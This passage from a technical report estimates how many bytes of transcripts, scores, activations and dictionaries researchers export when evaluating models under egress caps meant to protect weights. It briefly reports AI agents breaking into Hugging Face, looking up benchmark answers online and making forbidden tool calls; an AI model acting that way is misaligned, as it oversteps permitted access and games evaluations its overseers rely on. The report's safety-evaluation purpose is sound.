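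The trials do test another way to control exports, which is to have people approve the code and decide who receives the result. This works well when the output is short, because a reviewer can read five answers or see that a program returns one percentage. A file with several gigabytes of activations looks like random numbers and is hard to check by eye. The reviewer would have to rely on the code that produced it, so a byte limit would be a useful second defence. OpenMined's output policies could probably include one, since they already specify how a result may leave.

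Developers may publish so few figures because the figures could reveal the size of a model's weights, which McCann-Sayles and Verma say can itself be highly sensitive. If a developer told an evaluator that the cap was 20 GB and that this was 1% of model size, the evaluator would know that the model takes up 2 TB. A developer can avoid this by stating the cap only in bytes, but then outsiders cannot tell how strict it is relative to the model's size.

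### Limits on text

In July 2026, Apollo Research called for outside evaluators to examine models at several points during training, because signs of deception might appear partway through and disappear before release. MINT Research reports that this would require raw reasoning text in bulk. Apollo has suggested protecting this text by keeping the work on machines that the developer controls and by limiting how fast the text can be exported.

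Competitors could train their own models on reasoning text that researchers take out, a process called distillation. A cap designed to protect the weights does little to prevent this. For Llama 3.1 405B, a cap of 1% of the weights' size, or 8.1 GB, would let out about two billion tokens of plain text. A developer worried about distillation would need to set a separate, much lower limit for reasoning text or make researchers read it on site.

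Researchers have already done some work on site. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt and two co-authors spent six days at OpenAI. MINT Research says they used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. The published report is a much smaller export than the material behind it. This arrangement suits questions that a few people can settle by reading, but makes it harder for others to check the conclusions against the transcripts.

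### What RUSI recommends for data that leaves

The report by Hurel and colleagues offers the broadest published guidance on outputs. It comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and draws on 39 experts, including staff from AI developers. Google supported the project.

To guard against model theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers use "no-export environments" and that evaluators have rules for storing, moving and keeping transcripts. They would also have contracts require evaluators to destroy data, and would ban collecting outputs in a way that would help someone imitate the model. They want evaluators to request only the access they need, and developers to make it technically difficult to extract anything more.

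The recommendations don't set a limit in bytes, and they leave some doubt about what a no-export environment is. The term presumably applies to weights and other sensitive internals, because evaluators would have no transcripts to store or destroy if nothing could leave. It is less clear whether it covers activations. Hurel and colleagues put reading weights and reading activations in the same category and rate its risk of model theft as high. But the only theft route they list for it is the direct removal of weights or parameters, which is little evidence of the risk from a file of activations. A developer who follows the report could reasonably ban all exports of activations, or allow a small sample after review.

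## How large are papers, scores and transcripts?

Text and scores, the main exports so far, are much smaller than the weights. The scores from a large evaluation fit in a few megabytes, and the transcripts usually fit in a few gigabytes. Transcripts get much larger when the logging software saves the same text repeatedly or when the model works from screenshots. Researchers who record the model's probability for every possible next token can end up with a file larger than the weights.

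### Scores

A results table for 20 models and 50 benchmarks contains 1,000 numbers, or about 8 KB at eight characters each. If results are recorded for each question, a row with the question number, model name, settings and score takes up about 100 bytes, so 10,000 questions come to 1 MB.

The model's answers add several times as much. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the average length of Claude Opus's answers on eight sets of benchmark problems. The averages ran from 164 tokens for short Python exercises to 1,083 for competition mathematics. At four bytes per token, 10,000 such answers take up 7 to 43 MB.

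Even a large study of agents (models that work through a task in many steps using tools) needs little data if it uses only scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. By October 2026 the collection had grown to 29,923 runs across 54 models, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed whether each run had passed or failed. That dataset is 3 MB at 100 bytes per row, and the outcomes alone would fit in 3.7 KB at one bit each.

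But scores leave out much of what other researchers need to check a result. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluation and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. When they graded the same saved outputs under different scoring rules, scores changed by up to 20.9 percentage points, and some leading models swapped places in the rankings. Records published by other teams also contained findings missing from the original reports. In one set of safety tests, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

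Kapoor and colleagues also found problems by reading their own logs. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and others had used the wrong credit card when booking flights. The team also found a data leak in one of the agent programs and discarded that program's results. They could not have discovered any of this from the scores alone, so evaluators have good reason to ask for transcripts even though transcripts are thousands of times larger.

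Masters and colleagues propose publishing the full record of each run, the scoring rules and a list of anything withheld. If an egress cap forced a team to leave out some transcripts, the list would show exactly which ones.

### Papers and figures

The preprint server arXiv, which hosts most machine-learning papers, held about 2.7 TB of PDFs in March 2023, or 1.2 MB for each of its roughly 2.2 million papers. The average is higher across all fields. OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, reports in *Full-text PDFs* that it stores 60 million PDFs in about 250 TB, or 4.2 MB each. Four megabytes is therefore a cautious allowance for a paper.

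Figures account for most of the difference between a small paper and a large one. arXiv advises authors in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every figure its staff have encountered can be compressed to less than 50 KB without significant loss of quality. Twenty figures of 50 KB take up 1 MB.

According to the same advice, plots with millions of points are a common cause of oversized files. A plotting program that saves in a vector format stores the coordinates of every point. At 20 bytes per point, a scatter plot of a million activations would be 20 MB, and anyone who opened the file could read the coordinates. The same plot saved as an ordinary image is far smaller and shows readers the same pattern.

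### Conversations and agent runs

At four bytes per token, an agent run of one million tokens takes up 4 MB, and 1,000 such runs take up 4 GB. Rinberg and colleagues say that gzip, a standard compression program, compresses most text to about a third of its original size, which would reduce the 4 GB to about 1.3 GB.

Their own measurements seem to contradict this, since gzip reduced real chatbot conversations only to 77% of their original size, but they measured that size after replacing each token with its number in the model's vocabulary, which takes about 15 to 17 bits. Since 77% of 16 bits is about 1.5 bytes, each token compresses to a little over a third of the four bytes it takes as plain text. Compression that uses a language model does better, and operators could use it to tighten a cap.

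The estimate of 4 GB assumes that the log contains each piece of text once. Agents usually resend the whole conversation to the model at every step, and a log that saves each request in full will repeat the early text many times. If a run has N steps and each adds k tokens, the saved requests contain

k + 2k + 3k + … + Nk = k × N × (N + 1) / 2 tokens

A run with 100 steps of 10,000 tokens each contains one million tokens of distinct text, but its saved requests add up to 50.5 million tokens because each request repeats all the earlier steps. The log grows from 4 MB to 202 MB, and 1,000 such runs take up 202 GB instead of 4 GB. Gzip removes little of this repetition because it only detects repeats within the last 32 KB, or about 8,000 tokens.

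Real agents resend text on this scale. In *Memphis* (2026), a case study of a single long agent task, one agent read between 77 and 109 million tokens per run, nearly all of it resent conversation, and wrote between 109,000 and 623,000 tokens. As plain text, the most it read in any run comes to 436 MB, and the most it wrote comes to 2.5 MB.

Logging software can avoid most of the repetition. Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally saved repeated messages in full. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, newer versions store each message once and compress logs better, which made them about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks and saves even more on longer tasks. Inspect's default file type also takes up about an eighth of the space of JSON, the plain-text alternative. A log can still reach several gigabytes, according to the manual.

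Inspect also lets researchers read only part of a log. The header contains the settings and overall scores. Summaries add each question, its target answer and its score, with images removed and long text cut short. A research team could export the header and summaries for every run, and full transcripts only for the runs that matter to its conclusions.

### How the estimates compare with released data

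Several public datasets can be used to check these estimates. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens in three large collections of chatbot conversations. Two of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, come from websites that offered people access to chatbots and recorded the conversations. The third, also called ShareChat, contains conversations that users had shared through public links. File sizes are available for a *chatbot_arena_conversations* dataset from 2023 and for a collection of software-engineering agent runs from NVIDIA. Two sessions with coding agents, *Agent traces* and stresearch-dev's *63430-traces*, are much longer than a normal conversation.

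| Released data | Records | Total size | Size per record | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 33,000 | 41.6 MB | 1.3 KB | measured |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | 2.3 GB | 2.3 KB | calculated |
| WildChat | 3.2 million | 52 GB | 16 KB | calculated |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 3.3 GB | 23 KB | calculated |
| NVIDIA's software-agent runs | 237,970 | 11.7 GB | 49 KB | measured |
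| HAL agent runs (2025) | 21,730 | 10 GB | 460 KB | calculated |
| Coding session, 494 tool calls | 1 | 6.19 MB | 6.19 MB | measured |
| Coding session, 1,750 tool calls | 1 | 142 MB | 142 MB | measured |

The calculated sizes are for uncompressed text and assume four bytes per token. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, the calculation is 2.02 million exchanges × 286 tokens × 4 bytes. Four bytes per token is only approximate because these datasets contain dozens of languages. The Chatbot Arena file is compressed, which helps explain why its records are smaller than LMSYS-Chat-1M's even though each contains answers from two models.

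In WildChat, about 79% of the tokens come from users. An outside researcher already has the prompts they sent in, so they could export only the model's responses. For WildChat, this would reduce the export from 52 GB to 10.7 GB.

HAL's 10 GB is calculated from the 2.5 billion tokens of model calls that Kapoor and colleagues collected, or about 115,000 tokens per run. This probably overestimates the amount of distinct text, because a count of everything sent in model calls normally includes earlier parts of the conversation each time they are resent.

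An earlier upload of HAL logs from late 2024, *results*, consists of encrypted zip files. The files for AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, are 7 to 14 MB each. One file for a software-engineering benchmark is 83 MB, and five for GAIA, whose questions require web searches and several steps of reasoning, are 109 to 296 MB each. If each GAIA file covers the 165 questions in the benchmark's public validation set, each question takes up 0.7 to 1.8 MB, which is up to four times the calculated average for a HAL run. Size clearly depends a great deal on the kind of task, and repeated text may account for some of the gap. Encryption may also have kept the files large, because zipping saves little space if the data was encrypted before it was compressed.

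The two coding sessions differ even more. The larger file has 3.5 times as many tool calls but is 23 times the size, with 81 KB per call against 12.5 KB for the smaller one. Both sessions were unusually long. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of their own everyday work with coding agents, averaging 100 tool calls each. At these sizes per call, an average session would take up 1.3 to 8.1 MB, and 1,000 sessions would take up 1.3 to 8.1 GB. The estimate of 4 GB for 1,000 agent runs falls within this range.

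### Screenshots

An agent that controls a web browser or a desktop may receive a screenshot at every step. HAL includes an agent that works from screenshots of web pages, and Inspect keeps images in its logs by default.

If each of 1,000 runs includes 100 screenshots of 1 MB each, the images take up

1,000 × 100 × 1 MB = 100 GB

The text of the same runs takes up 4 GB, or 1.3 GB after compression. Compression doesn't shrink screenshots much, because the usual image formats are already compressed. Storing screenshots in a JSON log makes them larger, because JSON can hold only text and the software has to write every three bytes of an image as four characters. The 100 GB of images would become 133 GB, although compressing the log recovers most of the increase.

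The result depends heavily on the assumption that each screenshot takes up 1 MB. With 100 images per run, the images take up as much space as the uncompressed text if each image is 40 KB. At 50 KB each, the size arXiv suggests for figures, including screenshots, the 100,000 images would come to 5 GB. Researchers could therefore save a lot of space by shrinking the images before export, as long as any text in them stays readable. They could also export images only from the runs they discuss and, for the other runs, use the text descriptions of each page that many browser agents already use.

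### What twenty researchers use in a week

The only published estimate of how much text safety researchers take out of models comes from Roy Rinberg. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, he estimated that about 20 of his peers in AI safety received a combined 5 GB a week of output from API calls and coding agents. They sent in roughly 20 times as much, or 100 GB. Rinberg calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and he doesn't say how he collected the figures or how much usage varied between people.

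Five gigabytes a week is 250 MB per person. At four bytes per token, that is 62.5 million tokens, about 100 times the most that the *Memphis* agent wrote in a single run. Some researchers do run experiments of that size, automatically generating answers to many thousands of prompts. The figure may also include more than text, because APIs add other data to their replies. It seems best to treat 250 MB a week as a generous allowance for an average researcher.

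The estimate also covers everything these researchers received while working, including code, failed experiments and answers nobody looked at again. A researcher inside the weight enclave could leave most of that behind. Over a 90-day project, 20 people working at this rate would receive about 64 GB, and they would probably need to publish only a small part of it.

Rinberg made the estimate for a team that runs a public model with a private LoRA, a small set of additional weights that adapts a model to a particular purpose. A LoRA may be only 10 to 200 MB. At the team's average rate of 0.7 GB a day, a 10 MB LoRA could be copied out in about 20 minutes, so a cap high enough for ordinary research text does little to protect weights that small.

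### Output probabilities

Researchers use the probabilities that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary to measure how confident it is, to compare two versions of it, or to find out how close it came to giving a different answer. Like the logits they are calculated from, the full set takes up hundreds of kilobytes for each token the model writes:

size per token = number of vocabulary entries × 2 bytes

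The table applies this to the three reference models. Its last column shows how many tokens a researcher could record before the file became as large as the model.

| Model | Vocabulary | Full probabilities per token | Tokens to match model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 524 KB | 103,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128,000 | 256 KB | 3.2 million |
| Kimi K2 | 160,000 | 320 KB | 3.1 million |

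The token takes up about four bytes as text, so for Llama the full probabilities are 64,000 times larger. They are also larger than the activation they are calculated from, which is a list of 16,384 numbers, or 32.8 KB. Llama multiplies this list by a large table of weights to produce all 128,000 values. A researcher outside the enclave would need that table as well as the activation to repeat this step.

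For most purposes, the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities are enough, and they take up about 120 bytes for each token the model writes. Suppose the model wrote 100,000 of the million tokens in each of the 1,000 agent runs. That text would take up 0.4 GB, and the top 20 probabilities would add 12 GB. Storing the probabilities of every token in Llama's vocabulary would instead take 25.6 TB, about 32 times the size of the model.

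The probabilities of the top 20 tokens don't show the exact probability of any other token, only that it is lower than the twentieth's. This is a problem for researchers who study rare events, such as a dangerous answer that a model would give once in a million attempts. They can often name the relevant tokens beforehand and export only those probabilities. A multiple-choice question with four options needs only four numbers, or eight bytes. To compare two versions of a model, a program inside the enclave can read both full sets of probabilities and save one number per token that measures how much they differ. At two bytes per token, these numbers take up half as much space as the text.

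## How large are datasets of recorded activations?

Unlike the size of a transcript, the size of an activation recording depends on the model's dimensions and on how many of its layers the researcher records:

bytes = tokens × layers recorded × width × bytes per number

At two bytes per number, each token produces the following amounts of data in the reference models.

| Model | One layer | All layers |
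|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 × 2 = 10.8 KB | × 62 = 0.67 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 × 2 = 32.8 KB | × 126 = 4.13 MB |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 × 2 = 14.3 KB | × 61 = 0.87 MB |

Actual files are often larger than the figures in the table. Some researchers store each number in four bytes, which doubles every figure. Four bytes is the default in SAELens, a widely used library for training dictionaries (Yeung, *How Small Can We Go*, 2026). Researchers may also record activations at several points, or sites, in each layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which then processes each token separately. Recording the output of both blocks as well as the residual stream roughly triples the file size.

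### From probes to dictionaries

A probe needs little data. To train one that detects false statements, a researcher might collect 5,000 statements and record one activation for each, at the last token and at one layer. On Llama 3.1 405B this takes up

5,000 × 1 × 16,384 × 2 = 164 MB

Researchers rarely know beforehand which layer will work best. If they record all 126 layers for the same statements, the file grows to 20.6 GB.

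A dictionary needs far more examples because it has to learn tens of thousands of features, many of them rare in ordinary text. Researchers train dictionaries on millions to billions of activations. The sizes below come from the formula.

| Recording | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, last token, one layer | 54 MB | 164 MB | 72 MB |
| 5,000 examples, last token, all layers | 3.3 GB | 20.6 GB | 4.4 GB |
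| 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, every token, one layer | 54 GB | 164 GB | 72 GB |
| 1 billion tokens, one layer | 10.8 TB | 32.8 TB | 14.3 TB |

For each model, the largest recording in the table is 200,000 times the size of the smallest, even though both contain activations from a single layer. A rule that allows or forbids "exporting activations" would therefore apply equally to a file that fits on a phone and one that needs a rack of disks.

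### Attention patterns and gradients

An attention pattern shows how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given token. Every layer has many attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes its own pattern. For a prompt of T tokens, a head produces one number for each token paired with itself or with an earlier token, which makes T × (T + 1) / 2 numbers. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in each of its 126 layers, so the patterns for one 1,000-token prompt take up

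126 × 128 × (1,000 × 1,001 / 2) × 2 bytes = 16.1 GB

The prompt is 4 KB of text, and its residual stream at every layer takes up 4.1 GB. Its attention patterns take up 16 GB, or 32 GB if the software also saves the zeros for later tokens. Kimi K2 has half as many heads per layer and about half as many layers, so its attention patterns for a prompt of this length take up 3.9 GB without the zeros.

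The size of attention patterns grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 10,000-token prompt, Llama 3.1 405B's patterns would take up 1.6 TB, about twice the size of its weights. A researcher who only wants to know which parts of a 1,000-token prompt influenced the next word can save just the last token's patterns, which take up 32 MB.

The full gradient of a single result, with one number for every weight, takes up 810 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. To compare how 100 training examples would each change the model, a researcher would need 100 gradients, or 81 TB. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gradient is zero for the weights of any expert that the text didn't use. For a one-token text, at most about 32 billion numbers in Kimi K2's gradient are nonzero, and these take up 64 GB. Longer texts use more experts, which reduces the saving.

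Many studies need only the gradient with respect to the activations, which shows how the result would change if the activations at a layer were slightly different. This gradient is the same size as the activations, or 33 MB for 1,000 tokens at one layer of Llama 3.1 405B.

### How much data have published projects stored?

The largest recordings come from teams that train dictionaries for many layers of a model and release them for others to use. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this for its Gemma 2 models. The team trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens, depending on its number of features, and stored each activation value in four bytes. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer took up about 110 TB (100 TiB). The same tokens would take up about 32 GB as plain text.

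The team recorded activations at three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models, for a total of about 17 pebibytes (PiB), or 19 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes each). Some longer runs and a few layers of the 27B model brought the total to about 20 PiB.

Lieberum and colleagues stored so much data because recomputing it would have cost more. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. The stored activations also let them retrain dictionaries to try different settings. Outside researchers have an even stronger reason to keep recordings, since they may lose access to the model when their project ends.

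He, Shu and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University trained the 256 dictionaries in *Llama Scope* without storing any activations. The dictionaries are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations take up 8 KB per token at one site. The team put the text at 2 bytes per token, roughly the space for a token's number in the vocabulary, which makes the activations 4,096 times as large as the text. The activations are 2,048 times as large as plain text at 4 bytes per token.

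In the method used by He and colleagues, the model fills a temporary buffer with activations and the dictionary trains on them in random order. When the dictionary has used half of the buffer, the model refills it. They estimate that saving the activations first would have required about 2 TB of storage for 244 million activations at one site. However, the model has to generate the same activations again for each dictionary size. The method also works only where the model is running, so a researcher outside the weight enclave can't use it.

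*Gemma Scope* has a larger successor, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes (PB) of "data", without separating activations from anything else. Activations plausibly make up most of it. The technical report, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), lists three sites per layer for the sparse autoencoders, plus transcoders on every layer. If the team again used 8 billion tokens and four bytes per number, three sites in each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would come to about 32 PB, assuming all three sites are equally wide.

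Training a dictionary-like network on all layers at once requires recording a lot of data, even for a small model. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers, on Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 2.5 GB of weights. The recorded activations for 300 million tokens took up roughly 20 TB. Storing each number in one byte and then compressing the file reduced this to around 4 TB, with a 12.5% error in the reconstructed activations. That is a fivefold reduction, but elsewhere the paper reports a reduction of up to 3.6 times, which would leave at least 5.6 TB.

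The table compares the reported volumes with what the formula gives for the same tokens, layers and precision.

| Project | What it recorded | Tokens | Reported volume | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma 2 9B | one site in one layer | 8 billion | 110 TB | 115 TB |
| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | three sites in every layer | 8 billion | 19 PB | 20 PB |
| *Gemma Scope 2*, all Gemma 3 sizes | several sites in every layer | no figure | 110 PB | – |
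| *CLT-Forge*, Llama 3.2 1B | all 16 layers | 300 million | 20 TB | 20 TB |

The calculated size matches the one reported in *CLT-Forge* if we assume two bytes per number and one activation per layer. But a cross-layer transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP block, which would take up 39 TB at two bytes per number. *CLT-Forge* may have counted only one of them or used fewer bytes per number.

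Some projects don't publish enough to calculate a total. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models and described their training without giving a token count. The models' dimensions do show how much the size of the activations per token depends on a model's design. The dense Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, so each token takes up 655 KB across all layers. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with more parameters, has 40 layers and a width of 2,048, so each token takes up 164 KB, a quarter as much.

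### Recording a trillion-parameter model

The closest published example to a current private model comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its February 2026 post, *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, describes recording activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons in writing before it answers. The activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression.

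Kimi K2 Thinking has the same width as Kimi K2, so the formula gives

3 billion × 1 × 7,168 × 2 = 43 TB

Compression therefore saved about a quarter, assuming that Goodfire started from two-byte numbers.

The engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models quickly. They gave the model existing text, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. SGLang splits long texts and mixes pieces of unrelated texts to keep the processors busy, so the modified program had to label each activation with its text and position, then put the activations back in order. It also copied the activations to a reserved area of memory before writing them to disk, so that writing to disk didn't hold up the model.

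With these changes, one machine with eight processors recorded activations for 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines could do the whole job in about six hours. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example speed for a naive approach, the job would have taken 347 days.

An egress cap would eliminate most of that gain in speed if the activations had to leave the enclave. The ten machines together produced about 2 GB of uncompressed activations per second. At 100 GB per day, the rate in Rinberg's example of a capped connection, exporting the 33 TB of compressed activations would take 330 days.

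Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train useful dictionaries for smaller models, but that a model of this size needs billions. The post reports no experiment comparing different amounts, so the figure of billions seems to be the engineers' judgement. Researchers have since tested how many different activations a dictionary needs, though on smaller models.

### How many different activations does a dictionary need?

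A dictionary can be trained on the same activations more than once. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how far this can reduce storage by keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying the number of different activations in the stored set, or buffer.

Repetition can't replace variety entirely, because a dictionary can't learn a feature that is missing from the buffer. If a feature appears in a share p of all tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that a buffer of U activations doesn't contain it is

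(1 − p)^U

A dataset of 20 million activations has about a 14% chance of missing a feature that appears once in ten million tokens. With 160 million activations, the chance falls to about one in nine million. The real chance can be higher because neighbouring tokens in a text are related.

The main experiment used activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary web text. It covered four dictionary sizes, from 16,000 to 128,000 features, and three training lengths: 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. For each combination, the researchers tried eight buffer sizes, for a total of 96 training runs. The largest buffer held every activation the training needed, and the smallest held 1/128 as many and repeated them 128 times.

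Each dictionary's score was its explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that it could reproduce. For the smallest dictionary and the shortest training, this share rose from 0.580 with one million distinct activations to 0.639 with 128 million. In every combination of dictionary size and training length, it rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

Koriagin and colleagues considered a buffer large enough if its explained variance was within 0.005 of the best result for that combination. Each buffer they tried was twice as large as the one before, so they reported a range from the first sufficient buffer to the next larger one. The last column gives storage sizes at 8,192 bytes per activation.

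| Features in the dictionary | Interval, 128 million total | Interval, 640 million total | Interval, 1.28 billion total | Storage for the longest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8–16 million | 20–40 million | 20–40 million | 0.16–0.33 TB |
| 32,000 | 16–32 million | 40–80 million | 40–80 million | 0.33–0.66 TB |
| 64,000 | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 80–160 million | 0.66–1.3 TB |
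| 128,000 | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 160–320 million | 1.3–2.6 TB |

In the longest training runs, doubling a dictionary's number of features doubled the buffer it needed. Increasing the training data from 128 million to 640 million activations raised the necessary buffer by a factor of 2.5 to 5 for all four dictionaries. Increasing it again to 1.28 billion raised the necessary buffer only for the largest dictionary.

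The researchers recommend the lower end of each interval, which makes the buffer 8 to 64 times smaller than one that stores a new activation for every training step. The reduction is largest with 16,000 features and the longest training, where the buffer holds 20 million activations instead of 1.28 billion and needs 164 GB of storage instead of 10.5 TB.

They also fitted a formula that converts repeated activations into an equivalent number of new ones. If N is the total number of activations shown to the dictionary and U is the number of different ones, each is repeated R = N / U − 1 times after its first use. The equivalent number is

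N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))]

R* measures how quickly repetition stops helping. The fitted values imply that R* is about 24 for a dictionary of 16,000 features and about 8 for one of 128,000. With a buffer of 20 million and a total of 1.28 billion, the smaller dictionary therefore learns as much as it would from about 470 million new activations, and the larger one as much as from about 180 million. The predicted explained variance (EV) is then

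EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

where D is the number of features in thousands and N_eff is in millions. The typical error across the 96 runs was 0.0048, about as large as the 0.005 tolerance. The formula is therefore a rough guide to buffer size. In half of the twelve combinations, it recommended a buffer one step larger than the measurements did.

### How far the saving holds

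The levelling-off also appeared in two other layers of Llama 3.1 8B, in three Qwen3 models and in three designs of sparse autoencoder. With 32,000 features and 640 million activations in total, a buffer of 40 million activations was enough for web text and for Python code, and 80 million was enough for mathematical text.

The saving depends on the tolerance, however. With a tolerance of 0.0025 and a total of 640 million, the largest dictionary needed 160 million different activations, which cut the saving from eightfold to fourfold. Koriagin and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. With a tolerance this small, chance variation could move a result to the next buffer size.

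Explained variance is also only one measure of a dictionary's quality. The researchers tested how well a language model could describe the features in words. This score came close to its best with buffers two to four times as large as they recommend. They consider the remaining differences small.

Two dictionaries can reproduce activations equally well using different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations, each against one trained on 500 million. The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well, but many of their features were different. In one common type of dictionary, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched features learned from 500 million, rising to 29% with 50 million. In an older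 type, the shares were 28% and 47%.

A small recording may be enough to measure how well dictionaries work in general. But a researcher who wants to report that a private model has a specific feature, such as one for concealing information, needs to know that the feature would appear again with more data. At two bytes per number, 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B take up 230 GB, and 500 million take up 2.3 TB.

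Some of the mismatch would remain with any amount of data, because training starts from random numbers. Yeung trained pairs of dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. Under a different matching criterion, only 23% of the features matched. The share rose to 42% with ten times as much training.

### Storing each activation in fewer bytes

Yeung used that 23% as a benchmark for compression. If compressing the activations changes fewer features than a new random start does, the loss is arguably acceptable, since researchers already tolerate the effects of random starts.

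Rounding each number to 4 bits, a quarter of the usual two bytes, failed this test. A new dictionary trained on the compressed activations recovered only 15.6% of the original features. A few positions in GPT-2's activations hold much larger numbers than the rest, and a scale wide enough for them leaves too few steps to distinguish the others. Adjusting each position separately to a common average and spread before rounding raised the share to 38%, with files of the same size. Keeping fewer numbers per activation preserved only 3% to 8% of the features.

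The tests covered only GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, both small by current standards, and Yeung trained the dictionaries for much less time than large projects do. Running an existing dictionary on the compressed activations loses much less than training a new one on them. With 6-bit storage, 99.9% of the features behaved almost exactly as before.

### Comparison with the weights

The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. For the longest training, Koriagin and colleagues recommend buffers of 20 to 320 million activations, or 0.16 to 2.6 TB, which is 10 to 160 times the size of the weights. Even the smallest buffer they recommend for any training length holds 8 million activations and takes up 66 GB, four times the size of the weights.

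If 4-bit storage worked as well for Llama 3.1 8B as for GPT-2, the recommended buffers for the longest training would shrink to between 41 and 330 GB. Even the smallest would be more than twice the size of the model's 16-bit weights, and it would cover only one of its 32 layers.

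## How large are trained probes and dictionaries?

A trained probe or dictionary is usually far smaller than the activations used to train it. Its size depends on the model's width and on the number of properties or features it covers, and more training text doesn't make it larger. The 3 billion activations that Goodfire recorded from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 33 TB, while a dictionary of 262,144 features for that layer would take up 7.5 GB. A set of dictionaries for every layer can still be larger than the model.

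### Probes, steering vectors and adapters

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It stores only one more number than the activation does, so it takes up about as much space as a single activation, or 32.8 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. One probe for each of Llama's 126 layers comes to 4.1 MB in total, and 1,000 probes for different properties at one layer come to 33 MB.

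Some probes are small neural networks. One with 512 internal units has about 16,384 × 512 numbers on Llama 3.1 405B, or 17 MB.

A steering vector is the same size as a linear probe. Researchers multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream while the model runs, which pushes the model towards or away from some behaviour. In an example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, and suppressing a single Chinese-language feature stopped the mixing. Repeating this requires only that feature's vector, which is 4 to 8 KB at the widths of the Qwen3 models.

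Low-rank adapters (LoRAs) are larger because they change the model's weights. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with a inputs and b outputs, an adapter of rank r contains

r × (a + b) numbers

Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has an attention matrix that is 16,384 by 16,384 and takes up 537 MB. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 16 × 32,768 numbers and takes up 1.05 MB, or 132 MB across all 126 layers. The total is within the typical range of 10 to 200 MB that Rinberg gives. Adapting every matrix in every layer at the same rank would take about 1.25 GB, so adapters for very large models can exceed that range.

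### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, the usual kind of dictionary, has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into a much longer list of M feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few values that remain. In the technical report for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind writes the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

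x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying it by the activation gives each feature a score, and the function σ sets low scores to zero. In Gemma Scope 2, each feature has its own learned threshold. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* instead keep a fixed number of the highest scores, either 50 or 100. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature. The rebuilt activation x̂ is a constant plus the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's score. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while penalising the use of too many features.

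The two matrices contain n × M numbers each. The thresholds and constants add only 2M + n more, which is about 0.02% for a dictionary on Gemma 3 27B, so

numbers in the dictionary ≈ 2 × width × number of features

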